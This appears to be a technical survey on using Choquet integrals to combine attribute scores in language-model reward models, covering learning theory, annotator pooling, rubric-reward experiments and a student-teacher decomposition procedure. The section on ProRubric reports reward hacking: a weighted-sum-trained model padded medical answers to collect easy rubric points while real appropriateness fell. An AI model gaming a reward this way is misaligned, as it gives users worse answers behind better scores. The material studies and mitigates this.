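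Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, bound the VC dimension of the rule "yes if the total exceeds a threshold". The lower bound is C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), the number of answers that are perfect on exactly ⌊n/2⌋ of the n attributes and worthless on the rest. None of these answers is at least as good as another on every attribute, so monotonicity does not restrict their order. The rule can accept any p of them and reject the others if the capacity puts mass 1/p on each accepted answer's set of perfect attributes and no mass elsewhere. The accepted answers then total 1/p and the others 0, so a threshold of 1/(2p) separates them. The upper bound is 2ⁿ, because the total is a linear function of 2ⁿ − 1 minima and the threshold adds one more degree of freedom.

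Counting minima in the same way gives upper bounds for restricted capacities, and Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani supply the lower ones.

| Attributes | Weighted mean | 2-additive | General capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 8 |
| 8 | 8 to 9 | 28 to 37 | 70 to 256 |
| 19 | 19 to 20 | 171 to 191 | 92,378 to 524,288 |

The lower bounds also apply to comparisons. An answer that scores t on every attribute has a total of t under any capacity, so comparing another answer with it amounts to checking that answer's total against the threshold t.

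In standard learning theory, the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension. By this measure, a general capacity on ArmoRM's 19 attributes needs at least 480 times as many comparisons as a 2-additive one. Requiring monotonicity hardly reduces this number, which surprised Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, who had thought the many constraints might limit the model's flexibility. They add that the VC dimension describes a worst case, and that methods with a very high or even infinite VC dimension can work well with a suitable penalty. The learning-theory guarantee covers only the accuracy of predictions, not that of interaction indices.

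### Fewer parameters

Restricting the capacity to pairs of attributes is the simplest remedy. In the ranking experiments, the 2-additive integral came within one percentage point of the general one on 14 of the 15 datasets, and sometimes beat it. The exception was car evaluation, which has rule-based labels and needed sets of more than two attributes. On that dataset, the restriction reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs from 97.7% to 94.1%. A 2-additive fit is also easy to program. When the integral is written with minima and maxima, ordinary logistic regression with non-negative weights and no constant term can fit it, though the developer should convert the weights to indices before interpreting them.

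The best k depends on the amount of data as well as on the true utility function. Ramel and colleagues used cross-validation to choose k, and for the lecturer evaluations the average was 2.3 with 200 training items and 3.6 with 800. A fit that stops at pairs may therefore only mean that there was too little data to support larger interactions.

#### Sparse masses

A k-additive model includes every set of up to k attributes, whether or not it is needed. A sparse model instead allows sets of any size but gives nonzero mass to only a few. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, credit Herin and colleagues with an algorithm that learns sparse Möbius masses from preferences without a preset k. In an example from the paper, someone values four items at 1, 2, 3 and 4 but dislikes having the first three together. Five parameters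 describe this preference, one for each item and one for the triple, whereas a full model up to triples has 14.

Gilbert and colleagues look for the simplest collections of sets that explain all the stated preferences, and predict a new preference only if all the simplest models imply it. They do not impose monotonicity, so the result need not be a Choquet integral. The method also requires that some model fit every comparison exactly, so it would fail on pooled preference data if two annotators disagreed about even one pair.

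Choquistic regression penalises the absolute values of the Möbius masses, using the usual penalty for getting sparse weights from noisy data. The masses sum to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is 1 plus twice the total size of the negative masses. This sum is 1.2 for the running example and exactly 1 for every capacity without negative masses, whether three masses are nonzero or all seven. In a 2-additive model, the penalty therefore discourages negative interactions (substitutes) but not positive ones (complements). This suggests that a positive interaction fitted with this penalty deserves some suspicion. Penalising only the masses of sets with two or more attributes treats both signs alike and leaves single attributes unpenalised.

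#### The Choquet kernel

A kernel method uses only a measure of similarity between items, called a kernel, and never computes the weights. Here the kernel is the sum, over all sets T, of one item's lowest score in T times the other's. *The Choquet Kernel for Monotone Data* (Fallah Tehrani, Strickert and Hüllermeier) shows how to compute this sum over 2ⁿ − 1 sets in time that grows only with n².

Sorting the scores avoids having to list the sets. Answer A's scores in ascending order are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest is the minimum of four sets, the next of two and the highest of one, so the seven minima add up to 4 · 0.3 + 2 · 0.7 + 0.9 = 3.5. The kernel applies the same count to two items at once.

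In a support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier, the Choquet kernel had an average error of 12.0% on house prices, against 12.8% for the popular Gaussian kernel and 22.6% for a polynomial kernel that also covers all interactions. On job applicants the errors were 5.1%, 7.1% and 10.4%, in the same order. The 0.8-point lead over the Gaussian kernel on house prices is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 5 to 7 points.

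The kernel method does not guarantee monotonicity. The learned set weights met 99.4% of the monotonicity conditions for applicants but only 88.6% for houses. Although each kernel value takes little compute even with many attributes, a standard kernel method needs a value for each pair of training examples, so 100,000 comparisons would require about five billion kernel values.

#### Hierarchies

A hierarchical model first combines attributes within groups and then combines the group totals. *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, by Bresson and colleagues (2020), does this with a neural network in which each unit is a 2-additive Choquet integral. If 19 attributes form three groups of five and one of four, the network has 65 masses, compared with 190 for a single 2-additive integral. Each unit is monotone, so the total is also monotone.

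However, the developer has to know the groups. Attributes in different groups can interact only through their group totals, so if correctness and safety are in different groups, the model cannot represent that these two in particular complement each other. The final total also contains products of weights from different levels, so the fit is no longer convex. Image classifiers with Choquet layers, such as *CHOQOLATE*, involve similar compromises.

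### When annotators disagree

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, but the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that they all give each response the same score. Pooling can create an interaction between attributes that is not present in any individual's preferences.

Suppose half the annotators judge only correctness and half judge only safety. Each picks the answer that is better on their own attribute 95% of the time, and picks at random if the two answers tie on it. Nobody's preferences contain an interaction. With answers that are either perfect or worthless on each attribute, the pooled choices are:

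| Comparison | Share choosing the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only, over neither | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Safe only, over neither | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Both, over neither | 95% | 2.94 |
| Both, over correct only | 72.5% | 0.97 |
| Both, over safe only | 72.5% | 0.97 |

If the dataset contains only the first three comparisons, a capacity fits them perfectly. Each attribute alone is worth 0.97 and the two together are worth 2.94, which is 1.01 more than their sum. Dividing by the scale of 2.94 gives an interaction index of +0.34. If the dataset contains only the last three, each attribute alone is worth 2.94 − 0.97 = 1.97, and the index is −0.34. The same people appear to treat correctness and safety as complements or as substitutes, depending on whether the developer collected comparisons with poor answers or with good ones. The index is zero only when the dataset contains a balanced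 mix of both kinds of comparison.

The example is constructed, so it shows that the effect can occur, not how often. But the cause is general. Averaging the choice probabilities of people with different priorities does not give a Bradley-Terry curve, and when a flexible capacity is fitted to those averages, its interaction terms absorb the discrepancy.

Pooling can also distort the ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, treat annotators as voters and build on a 2024 theorem by Ge and colleagues. The theorem shows that a linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss can rank answer b above answer a even if every annotator prefers a. Such a reward can also rank answers against a consistent majority. Later work extended both failures to polynomial rewards of limited degree, so adding interaction terms does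 not prevent them in general.

With fixed utilities, a Choquet integral is a linear reward whose features are the minima, so it can probably fail in the same way. The proofs do not establish this for minima with monotone weights, because their examples use specially constructed features. If a is at least as good as b on every attribute, monotonicity prevents any fitted capacity from putting b ahead. It does not guarantee that a ranks ahead when everyone prefers a but a is worse than b on some attribute.

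Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and look for the smallest corrections that make the totals agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. New answers have no correction, so a second version also penalises the linear reward for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of deliberations with labels from individual annotators, the linear reward from this second version violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley-Terry fit.

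A developer who wants to interpret interactions also needs such individual labels. With few attributes, the developer can fit a capacity to each annotator who made enough comparisons, or to each group of annotators with similar choices. Pooling cannot explain an interaction that appears in most annotators' own choices, but an interaction that appears only in the pooled data may reflect the mix of annotators and the choice of comparisons more than anyone's values.

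## Evidence that qualities of an answer interact

The most direct evidence that attributes interact comes from two 2026 experiments that trained language models on rewards with built-in complementarity and compared these models with ones trained on weighted sums. Neither experiment fitted a Choquet integral, but both rewards are Choquet integrals when the verdicts are yes-or-no and no weights are negative, so their capacities can be calculated from their formulas.

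### ProRubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) mainly concerns medical questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on rubrics with roughly 30 criteria each. A separate language model then judged its answers on the benchmark HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, the kind of score that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in text.

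Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria that applied. Two language-model judges that were given no rubric also chose the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

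The researchers attribute this to the model learning to collect easy points. A reminder to drink fluids can earn as much as the right decision about urgency, and the model produces the reminder far more reliably. They checked the reward for this problem before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a paraphrase changed it.

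The ProRubric method sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what to do next. A group gets credit equal to the combined weight of its criteria if all of them hold, and no credit otherwise. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

reward = the sum, over all groups, of the group's share of the total weight × the product of its verdicts.

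Because verdicts are 0 or 1, the product equals the lowest verdict. The formula is therefore the Möbius form of a Choquet integral, with a positive mass on each group and no mass elsewhere. The groups share no criteria, so criteria from different groups do not interact. In a group of three with weight 0.6, each criterion has an importance of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, and each pair has an interaction index of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

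A 2-additive capacity cannot reproduce this group of three criteria, in which an answer that meets only two earns nothing. If each criterion has an importance of 0.2 and the interactions are equal, monotonicity limits each interaction to 0.2. Even at that limit, an answer that meets two criteria earns 0.2.

Grouping three criteria changes how much the expected reward rises when the model improves on one of them. If the model meets each of the other two with probability 0.9, independently, the expected reward rises by 0.6 · 0.9 · 0.9 ≈ 0.49 per unit increase in the probability of meeting the third. If it meets each of them with probability 0.3, the rate is 0.05. In a weighted sum with equal weights, the rate is 0.2 in both cases.

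The formula describes the intended reward. In practice, the judge reads a group's description and returns a single verdict, so the equivalence holds only if the judge applies the rule literally.

### What recovers the lost appropriateness

The researchers trained many variants, three times each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
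| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

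Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Shorter answers recovered almost nothing. A rubric that tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicates also recovered almost nothing, which makes it less likely that the weighted sum merely had bad weights, although the researchers tried only one alternative set of weights.

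However, the results in the table are not evidence for complementarity in particular. A single overall rating, with no explicit formula, did as well as ProRubric. Partial credit also did as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the researchers do not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule.

The added criterion covers whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. With it, a plain weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping, so the original rubric may have lacked an attribute as well as an interaction. The researchers left the criterion out of ProRubric because it closely resembles the physicians' own criteria. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness by another 6.3 points, so it does not simply duplicate the effect of grouping.

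Even ProRubric stayed well below the untrained model. Its reward is still a sum across groups, so adding material still raises it, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, against 3,000 before training. Merging all the criteria into a single group makes the reward the minimum over the criteria, which removes this incentive. But then, in about two thirds of the batches of answers to one prompt, every answer received the same reward, so the training algorithm could learn nothing from those batches.

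The effect also varies by subject. With four general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5.

### GEAR

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026) covers criteria that are prerequisites for others. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong. Before training, the paper's method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a graph of these dependencies for each rubric. Each dependency has a retention factor, the share of the dependent criterion's score that is kept if the prerequisite fails completely. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion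 applies.

Let f be the score for correct facts and e the score for use of evidence. With equal weights and a retention factor of 0.2, the reward is

total = 0.5 · f + 0.5 · e · (f + 0.2 · (1 − f)) = 0.5 · f + 0.1 · e + 0.4 · f · e.

An answer that only has correct facts gets 0.5, one that only uses evidence well gets 0.1, and one that does both gets 1. These three numbers are the capacity, and the interaction index is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The importances are 0.7 for the facts and 0.3 for the evidence, so the graph adds an interaction and also shifts weight towards the prerequisite, the facts.

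At scores of (0.5, 0.5), GEAR gives 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.40, while the Choquet integral with the same capacity gives 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.50. They differ because GEAR's reward is the multilinear extension of the capacity, which treats the scores as independent probabilities, so both criteria hold together with probability 0.25. The Choquet integral instead treats 0.5 as a level that both criteria have reached.

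The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. An answer with 0.9 for facts and 0 for evidence gets 0.45 from both formulas, so it ranks above the balanced answer under GEAR and below it under the Choquet integral. GEAR's interpretation fits the medical benchmark, where the judge reports probabilities, but it fits less well in writing and law, where the scores are ratings and partial credit.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward and averaged its results on a medical, a writing and a legal benchmark. The weighted sum reached 66.4, hard gating 64.0 and GEAR 72.6. A Llama model showed almost the same pattern (66.6, 64.1 and 73.9). Randomly rewiring the dependencies lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B to 65.6, so suppressing credit helps only if the dependencies make sense.

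They also varied how much a failed prerequisite reduces credit. The interaction indices below are calculated from their retention factors for a strong prerequisite, again with two equally weighted criteria.

| Retention factor | Interaction index | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weighted sum) | 0 | 66.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.28 | 70.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 72.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.48 | 71.6 |
| 0.002 | 0.50 | 68.0 |

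GEAR still beat the weighted sum when suppression was almost complete, whereas hard gating did worse than the weighted sum. So hard gating probably falls short partly because it turns an uncertain prerequisite score into a yes-or-no decision.

GEAR was not compared with a weighted sum that used the shifted weights (0.7 and 0.3 in the example), so some of its gain may come from giving prerequisites more weight rather than from the interaction.

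Another comparison in the paper shows that interactions depend on how a developer words the attributes. For example, "uses evidence" interacts with factual accuracy, but "uses evidence and gets the facts right" already includes that interaction. The researchers wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it and used a weighted sum again. This scored 69.9, achieving more than half of GEAR's gain.

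### Better training or a better description of values?

The benchmark scores in the GEAR experiments are weighted sums of rubric criteria. Models trained on GEAR's reward scored higher on these benchmarks than models trained to maximise a weighted sum. ProRubric also achieved higher coverage than weighted-sum training, and its measure of appropriateness is a weighted sum too.

These results show that a reward with interactions can be a better training signal. This may be because it steers training towards harder criteria, or because it discounts verdicts that the judge tends to get wrong. Either could be true even if people don't value qualities in combination. In a blind test of 250 pairs, human evaluators preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 72.9% of the comparisons that were not ties. But those answers met more of the criteria, so someone who adds up the criteria could have preferred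 them too.

The experiments also say nothing about substitutes. Without negative weights, both rewards have only non-negative masses, so every interaction index is zero or positive.

### JudgeProfile

Preference labels are more direct evidence of what people value. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes. For each model and data source, they fitted a weighted sum of these comparisons to the data's preference or benchmark labels. On new pairs, the weighted sums agreed with the labels 71.97% of the time on average, while the models' own overall choices agreed 66.48% of the time.

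If interactions matter, a more flexible method should do better. For four of the models, Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model itself on all the training labels.

| Model | Weighted sum of attributes | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.49% | 72.94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.58% | 73.50% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.29% | 75.65% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 72.04% | 68.48% |

With the full data, fine-tuning scored 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher on three models and 3.6 lower on the fourth. With only 256 labels per source, it scored lower on all four. Cao and colleagues list interactions and prompt-dependent weights as possible reasons for the full-data gap. Fine-tuning can also change how a model detects the attributes, or pick up qualities outside the list of 87. The gap is therefore compatible with interactions, but it is small and could have other causes.

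These data are also poorly suited to finding interactions, because they record only which response has more of an attribute. Two dangerous answers can produce the same comparisons as two safe ones, yet a Choquet integral may prefer the first answer in one pair and the second in the other. Multiplying the comparisons on two attributes does not help, because swapping the responses reverses both comparisons and leaves their product unchanged, so the product cannot show which response was preferred.

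### Three rival explanations

#### Diminishing returns within each attribute

A reward can protect weak attributes without any interaction. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took up the Inada conditions from economics, under which each additional unit of a good adds less than the one before. In the version that worked best, their Inada transformation replaces a reward r by

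ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above a threshold τ, and 2 · (r − τ) if it is not.

One experiment transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to an unchanged helpfulness reward. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on this total beat one trained on the sum of the two original rewards in 75% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

Diminishing returns also explain the running example. With the original weights of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and only safety transformed, using a threshold of 0.6, B scores higher than A (0.315 to 0.195) and A′ scores higher than B′ (0.508 to 0.466). These totals fit both of the reader's choices without any interaction between the three attributes.

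#### An "and" that becomes a sum

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the aim that an answer should be good in every respect. They call it good on an attribute if it would beat a chosen reference answer there, which in the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref for the reference answer's reward. If judgements on different attributes are independent, the probability of being good on all of them is a product. The logarithm of a product is a sum:

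log P(good on all attributes) = the sum, over all attributes, of log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two attributes, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The product of the probabilities is about 1.8 times as large for the first answer (0.81 against 0.45), so training on the logarithm of that product favours the first, more balanced answer.

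The product of two attribute scores corresponds to a capacity that gives weight only to the full set of attributes, with an interaction index of 1. The sum of their logarithms has no interaction but ranks all answers in the same order. Whether two attributes interact can therefore depend on the scale used for the total.

In experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, Wang and colleagues found that a sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. They counted an answer as a success only if it exceeded the starting model's median on both attributes. The result cannot be evidence that people want both, because this measure of success already assumes that they do.

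#### Signs of one hidden quality

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric like an exam in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They model each answer as having a single hidden quality, and each criterion as having a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the probability of passing rises with quality. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that quality is normally distributed, estimates the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, and uses that estimate as the reward.

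If the probability of passing follows a logistic curve, this reward ranks answers by a weighted sum of their verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve instead, which makes the ranking depend on difficulty as well. Apparent interactions can then arise from the estimation alone. Take two criteria with discrimination 1 and a standard normal distribution of quality:

| | Fails both | Passes one | Passes both | Interaction index after rescaling to 0–1 |
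|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both easy (difficulty −1) | −1.27 | −0.56 | 0.35 | +0.12 |
| Both hard (difficulty +1) | −0.35 | 0.56 | 1.27 | −0.12 |

If two criteria are both easy, failing one is strong evidence of a poor answer, so an answer that passes only one earns less than half the full credit and the criteria look like complements. Two hard criteria look like substitutes, because passing just one is strong evidence of a good answer and earns more than half the credit.

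In Yazdani and colleagues' data, the hidden quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. These figures describe how verdicts correlate, so people could still value the criteria in combination. One model trained with the method as its reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with a weighted sum, but two other models did about equally well with either reward. The researchers trained each version only once.

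### Observations that would separate them

The diminishing-returns explanation can be tested by comparing two equally safe answers at different levels of safety. Suppose the scores for correctness, safety and clarity are (0.7, s, 0.4) for one answer and (0.5, s, 0.9) for the other. Under the capacity of the running example, the clearer answer has the higher utility when s is 0.3 (0.46 against 0.43), and the more correct answer has the higher utility when s is 0.9 (0.73 against 0.70). In a sum of separately transformed scores, safety adds the same amount to both answers, so changing s cannot reverse the preference, whatever the shape of the curves. The same is true of the sum of logarithms. A reliable reversal would therefore rule out both explanations, but it would show only that safety complements correctness more than it complements clarity.

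If the preference doesn't reverse, trade-off rates can still help distinguish a Choquet integral from diminishing returns or logarithms. An experimenter can lower safety in small steps and ask how much extra correctness makes up for each one. In a Choquet integral of scores on a common scale, the rate stays constant until two scores cross and then jumps. With diminishing returns or logarithms, the rate normally changes gradually as the levels change.

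A hidden quality can also produce reversals, so detecting it takes a different test. A developer could fit the same kind of capacity separately to preferences over answers from a weaker model and answers from a stronger one. If people value the attributes in combination, the interaction indices should stay roughly the same, provided that both sets of answers vary enough to determine them. If the criteria are only signs of quality, the indices should shift as the criteria become easier to pass, and may change sign. An experimenter could also correct one factual error and change nothing else. If accuracy and safety are complements, the gain from the correction should depend on how safe the answer is. If accuracy matters only as a sign of overall quality, the correction should make little difference.

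## Decomposing a trained reward model step by step

No published reward model for language models seems to combine its attributes with a Choquet integral. Five arXiv searches and two wider web searches in early December 2026 found none, and neither did an earlier round. The closest works use the integral for another purpose or use another formula. In *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025), a language model completes six smaller tasks to determine whether one event caused another, and a Choquet integral combines its answers. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the integral to an agent's uncertain future, where it amounts to assuming the worst of several probability distributions. *C-MORAL* (2026) trains a language model to improve molecules, using a geometric mean or a smooth minimum of the property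 scores as a nonlinear reward, because a plain average lets the model maximise one easy property at the expense of another.

A Choquet decomposition of a reward model is still a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts on image classifiers and tabular data, but not on reward models.

### Two routes

One option is to build the integral into the reward model as its final layer. In ArmoRM, for example, a Choquet integral would replace the weighted sum of the 19 attribute scores, and the developer would learn its weights from comparisons. The integral's output would be the reward, so its terms would account for all of it. But this produces a new reward model, so it doesn't explain one already in use. It also doesn't make the attribute scores easier to interpret. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe this problem for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Its score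 for "tail" goes up on photographs that show only a cat's face, because CLIP mixes up related concepts.

The other approach is to leave the trained reward model unchanged and fit a Choquet integral to its scores. A developer can do this with any reward model that returns a number, including someone else's. The integral explains the reward model only as well as it reproduces those scores, so the developer has to measure how far its outputs differ from them.

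Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, partly followed the first route. They gave a reward model the text and four measured features: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it is a refusal. Ten language models that used only the text scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 0.5. The best model with the added features scored 0.84. They report that single features had weak effects and that interactions mattered. However, each feature in their formula interacts with the many unnamed coordinates of the model's internal state, so the formula doesn't show whether two named qualities are complements.

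### The procedure for a student

1. Choose a short list of attributes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a practical way to do this. The researchers showed GPT-4o pairs of answers with their rewards, asked which attributes might explain the difference, grouped the suggestions and compared them with lists in the literature. The list should include qualities that nobody values but the teacher may reward, such as length. Otherwise the student will credit their effect to whichever attributes go along with them.

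2. Score several answers per prompt on every attribute. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses about 30 pairwise judgements per option and attribute. A language model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and only consistent verdicts count. A Bradley-Terry fit then turns the verdicts into scores.

3. Put the scores on a common scale. Scores from language models tend to be skewed and to bunch near the middle, according to studies cited in *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026). Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero, so they are not comparable across attributes. Including a worthless and a perfect answer for each attribute fixes the two ends of the scale at 0 and 1. The levels in between still need marginal utility functions.

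4. Fit the integral to the teacher's rewards. With the utilities fixed, the student's prediction is

 predicted reward = b + the sum, over all non-empty sets T, of w(T) · the lowest utility in T.

Each prompt has its own constant b, because reward levels cannot be compared across prompts. The developer minimises the squared error subject to the monotonicity conditions, which is a convex problem.

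5. Measure agreement on answers and prompts that played no part in the fit. The share of pairs that student and teacher rank the same way is one measure. The share of the variance in the teacher's rewards that the student leaves unexplained, within each prompt, is another.

6. Report that unexplained share next to the same figure for a weighted sum and for a sum of curved utility functions. If the three are about equal, the interactions add nothing.

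7. Edit answers, changing one attribute at a time, and compare the change in the teacher's reward with the student's prediction.

The fourth step provides more information than learning from people, because a reward model returns a number for each all-or-nothing answer, which gives the distances between answers as well as their order. A person who compares these answers reveals only the order, which is one reason why, as Kaldjob Kaldjob and colleagues note, the preferences rarely determine a unique capacity.

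The last step is still necessary when the student and teacher agree on ordinary answers. If safe answers also tend to be long, a student that gives weight to safety may predict the rewards of a teacher that only counts words. An edit that makes an answer safer without making it longer would reveal the error.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented reward model and one prompt. The three attributes are, as before, correct (c), safe (s) and clear (l). Someone writes eight answers to the prompt, one for each subset of the attributes, and scores them with the reward model. Each answer is perfect on the attributes in its subset and worthless on the others.

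| Perfect on | none | c | s | l | c, s | c, l | s, l | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| (Reward + 1) / 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding 1 and dividing by the scale factor γ = 4 gives the capacity of the running example. A 4-point lead means the model predicts that people will choose the perfect answer over the worthless one 98% of the time.

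Multiplying the Möbius masses by 4 expresses them in units of reward:

predicted reward = −1.0 + 1.2 · c + 1.2 · s + 0.8 · l + 1.2 · min(c, s) − 0.4 · min(c, l).

The student can now predict the rewards of answers it has not seen, such as A (0.9, 0.3, 0.7) and B (0.6, 0.6, 0.5).

| Term | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correctness | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.36 | 0.72 |
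| Clarity | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Correct and safe together | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Overlap of correct and clear | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Predicted reward | 1.08 | 1.36 |

This breakdown shows why B scores higher than A, which a single score would not. A's lead on correctness exactly cancels B's lead on safety, and B wins because it is both fairly correct and fairly safe.

The eight rewards alone cannot test the student, since a general capacity can reproduce any eight numbers that never fall when an attribute is added. One partial check is to fit a 2-additive capacity to the first seven rewards and use it to predict the eighth, the reward for the perfect answer. Here it predicts 3.0, and a different reward would mean that all three attributes interact. Another partial check is to test an answer with intermediate scores, for which different formulas make different predictions. The weighted sum below uses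 the same scale, with the importances 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 as weights. A′ and B′ are the safer versions of A and B from the earlier example.

| Answer | Choquet integral | Multilinear extension | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| B | 1.36 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| A′ | 2.04 | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| B′ | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.06 |

If the reward model gives A about 1.4, the Choquet student's prediction for A is wrong. A reward near 1.08 would be evidence against the weighted sum, but it would not favour the Choquet integral over the multilinear extension. B is the better test for comparing those two.

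### When a prediction fails

Suppose the reward model actually gives A, B, A′ and B′ the scores 1.60, 1.30, 2.10 and 1.80. The student still ranks five of the six pairs the same way as the reward model, but it leaves 82% of the variance in these four rewards unexplained, nearly all of it because of its error on A. A developer who published only the ranking agreement would hide the poor fit.

The student's prediction for A is 0.52 too low, and there are at least three possible reasons. The safety scorer may have been too strict, as the prediction would be right if the safety score were 0.52 instead of 0.3. The teacher may reward something that isn't on the list, such as A's length. Or the attributes may combine in a way that a Choquet integral can't represent.

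Edits can help tell these apart. If cutting repetition from A lowers its reward while the three attribute scores stay the same, the list is missing an attribute. To test the formula, the developer can make both A and B slightly safer. The student predicts that 0.1 more safety raises A's reward by 0.24 but B's by only 0.12, because safety is A's lowest score, while in B it is already level with correctness. The weighted sum predicts 0.18 for both. Lowering B's safety by 0.1 should reduce its reward by 0.24, twice the gain from raising it. A neural network's rate probably won't change so abruptly, so a gradual change around that point would be enough to support the student's formula.

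The wording of the answers adds noise to the rewards. Suppose irrelevant choices of phrasing move each of the eight rewards by a standard deviation of 0.5. The interaction index of correctness and safety, which is 0.3, then has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single set of eight answers barely distinguishes complements from independent attributes. Averaging over ten differently worded sets reduces the standard error to about 0.06.

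The eight answers are also unusual. People rarely write answers that are perfectly correct, dangerous and unreadable, and the reward model may not have been trained on any. Its scores for such answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it scores ordinary ones. It would be safer to fit mostly on ordinary answers and add the artificial ones where the ordinary ones leave an interaction undetermined.

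### A Choquet student for an image classifier

The closest precedent for the student comes from computer vision. Atienza, Bresson and colleagues (*Cutting the Black Box*, 2024) used trained image classifiers as teachers and CLIP to score each image on a dictionary of concepts, such as "beak shape" or "ship hull". For each class, the student has a small tree of 2-additive Choquet integrals. The lower integrals combine groups of concepts, and the top one combines their outputs into a score for the class.

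One part of their training loss makes the student match the teacher's outputs, and the other tries to make it do so for the same reasons. For the second part, an extra network learns to reconstruct the teacher's last internal layer from the student's group totals, and the group totals from that layer. If both reconstructions succeed, the student and teacher carry similar information. Reward models also have a last internal layer, so this step would transfer to them. Successful reconstruction is weaker evidence than an edit, though, because a layer can contain information that the final score ignores.

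The results depended heavily on the teacher and the number of classes.

| Images | Classes | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG | 85% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Vision transformer | 95% | 85% |
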